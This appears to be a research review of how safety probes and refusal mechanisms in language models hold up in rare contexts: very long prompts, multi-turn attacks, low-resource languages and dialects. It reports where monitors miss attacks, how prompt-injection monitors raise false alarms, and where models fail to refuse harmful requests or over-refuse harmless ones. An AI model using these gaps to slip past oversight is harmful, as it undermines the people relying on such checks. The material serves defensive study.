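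Luikham also found that the best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe was only 53.0% accurate on spontaneous deception. A developer who chose steering vectors by how well they detect deception would have rejected one of the most effective ones.

### Cyberattack requests in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied the change from short prompts to very long ones. The researchers built probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

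They trained the probes on short attack requests, ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions and a few multi-turn conversations. They set each threshold using only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Then they tested the probes on more data of each kind and on formats not used in training. The main new format was a long prompt with a request placed before, after or between large blocks of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

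The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify each prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
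| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens that score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, which clearly signals an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up to more than the weights on the attack.

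The MultiMax probe avoids this by keeping only the highest scores in the prompt. It missed hardly any long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. Longer prompts are more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly by accident. If one passage in a million did so, and passages were independent, a prompt with 900,000 passages would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

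The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short attack still stands out but a single odd token matters less. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further tests.

Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well as changing the architecture. The added prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts.

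No architecture helped as much with conversations in which the user reveals a harmful aim over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of these attacks, three times the share of short attacks it missed. The training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, so they were a rare context in the sense used here. Some of the gap is probably because multi-turn attacks are harder to detect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more of them. The same probe missed 42.5% of short attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, a format absent from the training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that wide coverage needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

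An ordinary test on held-out examples would not have revealed the problem with long prompts. When the researchers tried the architectures on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe performed as well as any of the new ones.

Changing how a probe represents activations has had mixed results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, converted activations into features that people can interpret more easily. Probes trained on these features often did worse than plain logistic regression on eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as names of cartoon characters in place of historical figures. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. This raised AUROC from 0.63 to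 0.75 when a probe moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, but gave no average gain for probes trained to imitate a guard classifier.

### False alarms in a new domain

A probe used outside its training domain may produce more false alarms rather than more misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which answers an expensive, reliable annotator should check. With thresholds that caught 90% of lies, probes trained in the same domain flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers in all models above 1 billion parameters. For Qwen models, that share exceeded 30% when the probes were trained on a different set of lies.

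With a probe from another domain, the trained models lied undetected at close to the same rate as with a same-domain probe, especially at strict thresholds. However, the mismatch led to extra checking of truthful answers. Training probes on text written by people and other models had a similar effect. For Llama 8B, these probes flagged more than half of the model's own truthful answers at the strictest settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a probe's training data must cover the domain where developers will use it.

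In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on AI agents that read text containing hidden malicious instructions. Each test case had ten attempts at a task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. Gao set thresholds on 100 cases so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of cases would have a false alarm. On new tasks, the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and a version that also used the text did so in 20.0%. Rates that high would have been very unlikely if the new cases had resembled the old ones.

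Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This is partly because more attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one.

### What each remedy requires

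Developers who already have a pooled classifier can adapt it in several ways, each of which needs different information about the context.

| Remedy | Needed for each new prompt | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each context | its context | harmless examples from each context, plus harmful ones to check the catch rate |
| Separate probe for each context | its context | enough examples of both kinds to fit a direction |
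| Multicalibration | features that identify its groups | labelled examples from all the groups |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | only the classifier's score | a second classifier that works in the context |

### Separate thresholds and probes

A separate threshold corrects shifted scores but not a wrong ranking, so it cannot rescue a probe with an AUROC of 0.55.

Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of harmless examples that can guarantee a false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer takes m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were α, the chance that all m cases fell below it would be (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

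m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

A limit of 10% takes 29 cases, 5% takes 59 and 0.1% takes almost 3,000. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They must also come from the context in question, and a rare context has too few. Gao did not claim separate control for each group of tasks, because several groups had too few cases.

A domain may need its own threshold even when the pooled false-alarm rate is low. At Gao's 5% setting, a monitor that read only the agent's text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, which is reason to collect more data before changing the threshold.

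Changing a shared threshold can also affect contexts unequally. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in setting their threshold, the rolling-window probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 16.7% for short attacks and from 26.3% to 39.4% for multi-turn attacks, a larger increase in percentage points.

Separate probes can also correct the ranking. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared many probes for deception. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108, which is an upper limit because a developer cannot choose that way. On synthetic data, probes matched to a type of deception known in advance also often beat the baseline. In real use, someone would first have to work out which type to expect.

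### Multicalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated within some groups. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, reports that the average gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

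Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate within each of many groups, which can overlap. One prompt might belong to the groups "medical", "in Swahili" and "multi-turn" at once. The standard procedure starts from existing scores and corrects them in steps:

1. For each group and each score level, compare the score with the actual frequency of harm.
2. Find the largest mismatch, measured as the squared difference multiplied by the share of all examples it affects.
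3. Replace the score for those examples with the actual frequency.
4. Repeat until every group's remaining mismatch is below a limit.

The usual definition multiplies a group's average squared error by the group's share of the data and requires the result to be at most α, so it allows larger errors in rare groups. If α is 0.001, the typical error can be as large as √(0.001/0.5) = 0.045 for a group with half the data and √(0.001/0.01) = 0.32 for a group with 1% of it. An error of 0.32 is large enough to turn a score of 0.8 into 0.5. A developer can set a stricter limit, but then needs more examples from the rare group to measure its error reliably.

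Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that scores calibrated by topic can still be miscalibrated for groups defined by the model's reasoning. They scored answers from the model Qwen3-8B by how likely each was to be correct. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. Within this set, only 50.0% of answers were correct where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

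Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning cut the average squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets. Using the reasoning groups without topic labels also improved calibration within topics. That could help where the contexts are unlabelled, if the same signs of error appear in all of them. Fedorova and colleagues also reduced the error with reasoning groups in a test on unsafe answers.

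Developers don't always have to define the groups themselves. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that needs only the features that could define groups, such as country and age. It trains decision trees on those features and the original score to find the regions where the score is wrong. On 11 public datasets on topics such as income and credit, it lowered multicalibration error by 56% on average. In live trials at Meta, it beat the usual single correction curve on 24 of 27 models.

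These were general classifiers, not probes on language models. Some models in a wider evaluation at Meta also got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample and traced most of the failures to mistakes in specifying the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. Multicalibration cannot correct errors in contexts missing from its own data.

### Deferring uncertain cases

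A cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining prompts to a slower, more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A cascade, which sends prompts with uncertain probe scores to a second classifier, can be used without identifying the context, but it corrects only mistakes that fall in the uncertain range. Suppose the earlier probe's scores are centred at 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and the second classifier handles every score from 0.5 to 2.5 and is always right. In the context where all scores are 1.5 lower, the cascade cuts the share of harmful prompts missed from 50% to 16%. If scores are 3 lower, 69% of harmful prompts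 fall below 0.5 and the cascade passes them as harmless. Using this range also takes a lot of computation, because the second classifier has to run on 30% of prompts in the common context.

The second classifier must also work in the rare context. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, missed 55.4% of the long attacks, so sending uncertain long prompts to it could have turned some of the rolling-window probe's correct alarms into misses.

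## Rare languages: is harm unrecognised, or recognised and not acted on?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Amharic may have no internal signal that the Amharic request is harmful, or it may have one that does not trigger a refusal. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. A developer can make an existing signal trigger refusals with a few dozen examples, but creating a missing signal probably takes new training.

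Aziz and colleagues argue that a signal of harm usually exists and the model fails to act on it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the test behind this claim was too easy.

### Signs of harm where models seldom refuse

Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages, using machine translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates as percentages.

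| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource | Harmful refusal, medium-resource | Harmful refusal, low-resource | Harmless refusal, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Mean | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.9 |

They then computed one refusal direction from the pooled activations of ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing a direction computed from English alone in Qwen and Gemma, and about equally in Llama.

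The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six low-resource languages, even though no data from those languages was used to find it. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower in these languages, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. When this happens, the direction still ranks prompts by harmfulness, but the threshold for refusal is too high.

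Adding the direction to Qwen's activations restored much of the missing refusal, though it had to be added more strongly for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC that the model recognises harm, because adding the direction strongly enough can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### How the gate works

If the signal is there but shifted, a small classifier could read it and decide when to steer. Aziz and colleagues built their gate in five steps:

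1. For each of the ten high-resource languages, compute the direction from the mean harmless activation to the mean harmful one.
2. Keep only the part of each activation that lies in the space these ten directions span, called a rank-10 subspace. This reduces a Qwen activation from 3,584 numbers to 10.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those ten numbers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each kind from the target language.
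4. Use the labelled examples to choose the score above which the gate classifies a prompt as harmful.
5. While the model writes its answer, add the pooled refusal direction if the gate classified the prompt as harmful. Otherwise remove whatever part of the activation lies along that direction.

The size of the push is calculated from prompts in the high-resource languages. It is the score that a quarter of the harmful prompts exceed, minus the score that a quarter of the harmless prompts fall below. If those scores are 12 and 2, the push is 10. An Amharic prompt that scores 4 then moves to 14 if the gate classifies it as harmful and to 0 if it does not.

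The table compares selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages. Every intervention except the one marked used the 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

| Intervention | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
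| Gate | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Conditional activation steering (CAST) | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

With target-language examples, the gate did better than no intervention in all 18 combinations of model and language. On average, models with the gate refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. Their scores on a multilingual exam barely changed, and they ran at most about 2% slower. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 600. In most of the disagreements, it had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal, so the refusal rates are probably a little high.

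### CAST and AdaSteer

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024) presents CAST, a method designed for rules such as "refuse anything that isn't a legal question". A condition vector represents a kind of prompt, and a behaviour vector produces the refusal. CAST measures the cosine between the prompt's activation and that activation's projection onto the condition vector, and adds the behaviour vector if the result passes a threshold. The developer uses labelled examples to search for the best layer and threshold.

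Suppose the condition vector is (1, 0) and a harmful English prompt has the activation (3, 4). The cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If writing a prompt in Swahili always adds 4 to the second coordinate, the Swahili version is at (3, 8). Its cosine is only 0.35, so CAST does not steer it, even though the first coordinate, which represents harm, is still 3. Something like this may have happened in Qwen, where the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 28.8% without CAST and 28.9% with it. In Llama, CAST raised the refusal rate from 32.5% to 52.5% for harmful prompts, but also from 5.9% to 30.0% for harmless ones, so selectivity fell.

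*AdaSteer* (2025) describes a method that sets the strength of two pushes for each prompt, rather than making a yes-or-no decision. The strengths depend on where the prompt lies along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, so they could easily be wrong for a language whose prompts all lie in a different position. With the same examples as the gate, AdaSteer made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless prompts, and its mean selectivity was 6.8, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models.

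AdaSteer did better with the data its developers had released, averaging about 29, but this is also worse than no intervention. Both methods might do better if their own developers applied them, since Aziz and colleagues had to adapt them to a task they were not designed for.

### Why the gate backfired in Llama

Without target-language examples, the gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. Refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, but refusals of harmful prompts fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. The likely cause is the last step of the procedure. If the gate misclassifies a harmful prompt with a score of 4 as harmless, it lowers the score to 0, which removes the prompt's already weak push towards refusal.

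A gate that left such prompts alone, as CAST does, could not have reduced refusals of harmful prompts in this way. It also would not have corrected over-refusal, which removing the direction sometimes does. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless Yoruba prompts fell from 30.4% to 19.6% with the gate that used only high-resource examples.

The 32 examples of each kind corrected the problem. Llama's refusal rate rose to 48.0% on harmful prompts and was 6.5% on harmless ones, and its selectivity reached 41.5. When Aziz and colleagues tested the classifier without steering, even one or two examples of each kind often improved it noticeably. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving its threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction in the target language.

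A developer with no examples in one rare language can sometimes use examples from another. Aziz and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed harmful prompts and false alarms. For Gemma, examples from a different low-resource language worked about as well as examples from the test language (0.908 against 0.912). The difference was larger for Qwen (0.792 against 0.843) and largest for Llama (0.628 against 0.804).

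### Failures that remained

Even with the gate, the model failed to refuse many harmful prompts. The classifier missed some of them. It classified others as harmful and added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

| Model | Harmful prompts still not refused | Of these, missed by the classifier | Of these, steered without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
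| Llama | 52.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier could remove most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a third of Qwen's. In the most extreme case, Amharic in Qwen, the gate classified 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly, yet 52.1% of all harmful prompts got an answer that did not count as a refusal even after steering.

Some of those answers may have been harmless nonsense, because the judge had instructions to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. Such replies can be common. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), an automatic audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable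 answer. A model can therefore fail at a third point, when it has to write the refusal.

Aziz and colleagues also tested the gate on harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, which native speakers had written or corrected from machine translations. Refusal rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. However, steering every prompt without a gate gave almost the same rates, and the test had no harmless prompts, so it does not show whether the gate was selective.

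The classifier missed only 2% to 3% of the Indonesian prompts about locally sensitive subjects, but steering failed on 39.4% of them in Qwen and 49.8% in Llama, compared with 27.9% and 37.8% of all the Indonesian prompts. In most of these failures, the classifier detected the harm but the model still did not refuse.

### A harder test of recognition

The main weakness in the case for recognition is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues took them from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, but took the harmful prompts from sets of dangerous requests. A classifier can therefore tell the two apart by topic, tone or format without representing harm. In a similar English comparison, Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688.

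They therefore turned to hard negatives, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had introduced 250 safe English questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also included 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as a question about killing a person.

Balani and Panda trained a logistic regression probe on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then applied it to machine translations in nine other languages. They ran an easy test with negatives from Alpaca and a hard test with XSTest. In Qwen, the probe for the hard test scored 0.997 on the English XSTest prompts it was trained on.

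The last two columns below are estimates. They assume that Qwen's scores on the hard test follow two bell curves of equal width and that the developer finds the ideal threshold, halfway between them.

| Language | AUROC, easy, Qwen | AUROC, hard, Qwen | AUROC, hard, Aya | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 96% | 4% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 95% | 5% |
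| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 90% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 93% | 7% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 89% | 11% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 85% | 15% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 72% | 28% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 71% | 29% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 54% | 46% |

No threshold would make the Amharic probe reliable. A gate that relied on it would steer harmless prompts towards refusal almost as often as harmful ones. A gate could still help in Swahili and Telugu, but it would also steer more than a quarter of harmless prompts that contain alarming words towards refusal.

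Even in familiar settings, probes can have trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones that closely resemble them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and they reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on those collections. On pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Aziz and colleagues trained their gate on similarly broad data, so its low rate of refusing harmless requests may not hold for innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

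### Problems with the comparison

Balani and Panda wrongly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, yet use them as harmful examples. The contrast prompts are the unsafe ones, and their type begins with "contrast" in the repository that Röttger and colleagues published. The error probably affects only the description, because treating the 200 contrast prompts as harmful and the other 250 as harmless gives the correct labels.

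A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts changed between the two tests along with the negatives. The first test used AdvBench, a set of blunt instructions to do something dangerous, and the second used short questions from XSTest. XSTest's harmful questions might transfer poorly to Amharic whatever the researchers compared them with.

The layer also changed between tests, because Balani and Panda chose the one where the English probe worked best in each. In Qwen this was layer 13 of 28 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones, and in Aya it was layer 3 of 32 and then layer 20. Balani and Panda suggest that recognising harm takes more processing than recognising surface cues, which is plausible. But the best layer for English may be a bad one for Amharic. Testing both kinds of negatives at every layer would separate the effect of the layer from the effect of harder negatives.

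XSTest also depends on features of English. Some of its safe prompts use words with two meanings, such as "coke", and others use figures of speech, such as "killing time". A literal translation can make a harmless expression violent, and a good translation can remove the alarming word. *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023) checked Google's translations of 100 figurative sentences per language and found errors in 13% for French, 21% for Japanese and 40% for Hindi. Bad translation does not always ruin a probe, though, since the AUROC for Hindi in Qwen was still 0.931.

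### Controls for translation and tokens

To measure translation quality, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of characters. Amharic had the lowest score, 55.5, and the largest fall in AUROC. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still predicted the fall after the researchers adjusted for chrF (a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models).

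This makes it less likely that poor translation is the whole explanation, but chrF, which measures character overlap, can miss the errors that matter here. Each unsafe XSTest prompt differs from its safe counterpart by a small edit, and a translation can lose that edit while keeping nearly all the other characters.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, measured one form of this loss. They used three models to translate 710 pairs of short English statements with opposite meanings, such as that a refrigerator does or does not cause ham to cook. In Swahili, the models gave both statements identical translations in 63, 113 and 67 pairs. In Spanish, this happened in at most 5. Two of the three models belong to the NLLB family, and Balani and Panda used a smaller model from the same family.

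Automatic checks often failed to detect that meaning had been lost in translation. In 78 of the 113 cases where two opposite prompts had the same Swahili translation, LaBSE, a common similarity measure, accepted that translation for both. A classifier cannot separate two prompts that have become the same text, however well the model recognises harm.

The problem is probably smaller for XSTest than these figures suggest. Its pairs differ in content words rather than in a "not", and many of Wang and Hu's statements contained odd strings such as "ham_to_cook". When they replaced the underscores with spaces, the number of identical translations in the affected pairs fell from 63 to 31, although they changed another setting at the same time.

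The second control was how finely the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits each language. For the same prompts, Qwen's tokenizer produced about 1.1 tokens per original English word in Mandarin, 5.2 in Amharic and 8.2 in Telugu. A model has to reassemble words split into small fragments before it can recognise anything. After Balani and Panda adjusted for both this and chrF, resource tier was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the fall in AUROC, and token count was not one either.

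Nine languages are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Hindi is the clearest evidence that tokenization alone does not explain the drop in AUROC. Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi as finely as Amharic, but AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

### Probes trained in each language

Balani and Panda applied only an English-trained probe, and a failure to transfer does not prove that the model fails to recognise harm. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and harm raises the first in English but the second in Amharic. A probe trained on English would then do no better than chance in Amharic, even though the activations there clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts.

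In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained probes separately in each of 18 languages to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same structure and length, for example a letter that incites violence and one that encourages peace. In all three models, AUROC was at least 0.85 in the 13 languages of their upper three tiers, including Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, which they place in the lowest tier, AUROC fell towards chance in the later layers.

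For Swahili, this result favours the view that models recognise harm without acting on it, because the same Qwen model failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts. Together with the English-trained probe's score of 0.79 on XSTest, the result also suggests that some of the Swahili signal lies along a direction that an English probe does not use. In Yoruba and Zulu, the signal seems to be missing or very weak by the later layers. Amharic, where the English-trained probe did worst, was not among the 18 languages.

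These pairs are still easier than XSTest's in one respect, because a probe could separate "violence" from "peace" by detecting unpleasant words, whereas XSTest's harmless prompts also contain such words. The high AUROC in Swahili may therefore partly reflect detection of unpleasant words rather than of harm.

### Evidence from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues also conclude that models encode harmful ideas in these four languages without connecting them to refusal. Their main finding, that these languages mostly retained less than 10% of the English refusal direction, does not show whether the models recognise the harm, because the same result would occur if they did not recognise it or if they represented it along a different direction.

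Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations of the harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had adapted to local life. Within each language, the harmful-minus-harmless directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, which they take as a sign that the models represent the two versions as similar in meaning.

Part of that similarity comes from the calculation, because both directions are measured from the same average of harmless prompts. If that average is (0, 0) and the two harmful averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine between the two directions is 0.98, because the distance both versions share from the harmless prompts is much larger than the difference between them.

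Oppong and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average probability was about 1% for both versions. It was highest in Hausa, at 3.6% for literal prompts, and about 0.2% in the other three languages. Yet Hausa retained the least of the English direction overall, so the geometry did not predict where refusals would be most likely. The measure would miss refusals phrased differently or written in an unexpected language.

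The answers themselves provide the clearest support for their conclusion. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. Amharic answers were often repetitive or contained corrupted script, and Oppong and colleagues warn that the tokenizer splits Amharic heavily, which may have distorted their measurements. Language ability may well be the main problem in Amharic and a much smaller one in Swahili.

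### Repairs and a test that could decide

Whether a model fails to recognise harm or recognises it without acting on it probably varies by language and model, and the right repair depends on which is happening. If the direction found in high-resource languages still ranks prompts correctly in the rare language, a new threshold or a gate is suitable. If the model represents harm along a different direction in that language, the developer needs a separate probe and many more labelled examples. If no probe can detect harm, the model needs more training in the language, perhaps with a tokenizer that splits its words less finely. Developers could also translate each prompt into English before checking it, but the translation may lose the word that made the prompt harmful.

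An experiment could distinguish these cases by holding the harmful prompts fixed and changing only the harmless ones. Native speakers would need to check that translation preserved the difference between the harmful and harmless prompt in each pair, in every language. Researchers would then compare a probe trained in English with one trained in the target language, at every layer, and record whether the model refused each prompt. Both prompts in a pair should go in the same set, training or test, so that no probe is tested on a prompt after being trained on its counterpart.

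| English-trained probe on hard negatives | Target-language probe on hard negatives | Likely explanation for low refusal | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | the model recognises harm but does not act on it | new threshold or gate |
| fails | works | the model represents harm along another direction | separate probe for the language |
| fails | fails | the model represents harm weakly or not at all | more training in the language |

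The paired harmful and harmless prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues made in 44 languages could serve as a first draft for the test, although human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels. The test would also need more prompts than the 450 in XSTest. With that many, Balani and Panda's 95% confidence interval for Telugu ran from 0.67 to 0.90, so the probe could be nearly useless or fairly good.

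Even a probe that works in the target language shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Running the gate on the same prompts would test that directly. If the gate made the model refuse more of the harmful prompts but no more of their harmless counterparts, developers would have a working fix for that language. If it made the model refuse both, the gains Aziz and colleagues measured would depend on their harmless prompts being unlike the harmful ones.

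## Dialect tests with matched texts

Researchers test whether a model treats a dialect differently from the standard variety using matched texts, which express the same content in both. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" and "What my partner iPhone PIN?" mean the same thing. If a model refuses only the first, the wording must be the reason.

Matching also makes small differences easier to detect, because researchers can ignore every pair in which the model treats both versions alike. If dialect makes no difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to four requests only in dialect and to none only in the standard variety. Four tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%, so this could easily be chance. If all the remaining pairs go the same way, there must be at least six of them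 to get below the usual 5% limit.

The two texts must mean the same thing, and most researchers produce the dialect version by machine. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to turn mainstream American English into African American Language (or African American English). Speakers had approved the grammar rules. But students who spoke the dialect rated text from the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and only 3.01 for naturalness. A model might score such text badly because it looks odd rather than because it is dialect.

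Conversion can also lose meaning. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert exam questions into African American English, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.8%. When they converted the questions back, they found 93.7% equivalence in meaning. If the other 6.3% of questions had become unanswerable and GPT-4 had guessed among four options, its accuracy would have fallen by 0.063 × (82.5 − 25) = 3.6 points, only about a third of the 10.7-point drop.

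A third problem is that translation models may refuse to translate the most harmful items. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) translated 8,270 harmful prompts from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, into five regional ones. Their model refused 157 of the 41,350 translations, but retries and a second model recovered all but two. Dropping the refused prompts would have made the test slightly easier in the categories that matter most.

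### Reward models on African American Language

African American Language is very rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They converted each prompt and both its answers into dialect and checked whether the reward model still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell in every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points and about 4 on average. The fall was statistically significant in 12 of the 17 models.

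When the texts were in dialect, some reward models favoured harmful answers and others favoured needless refusals. On the question about the partner's PIN, one model favoured a refusal in mainstream English but an answer that supplied a PIN in dialect. Another model was tested on a question about where to have a sick dog put down. When the texts were in mainstream English, it favoured a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet, but in dialect it favoured a flat refusal. Mire and colleagues do not report how common each kind of error was.

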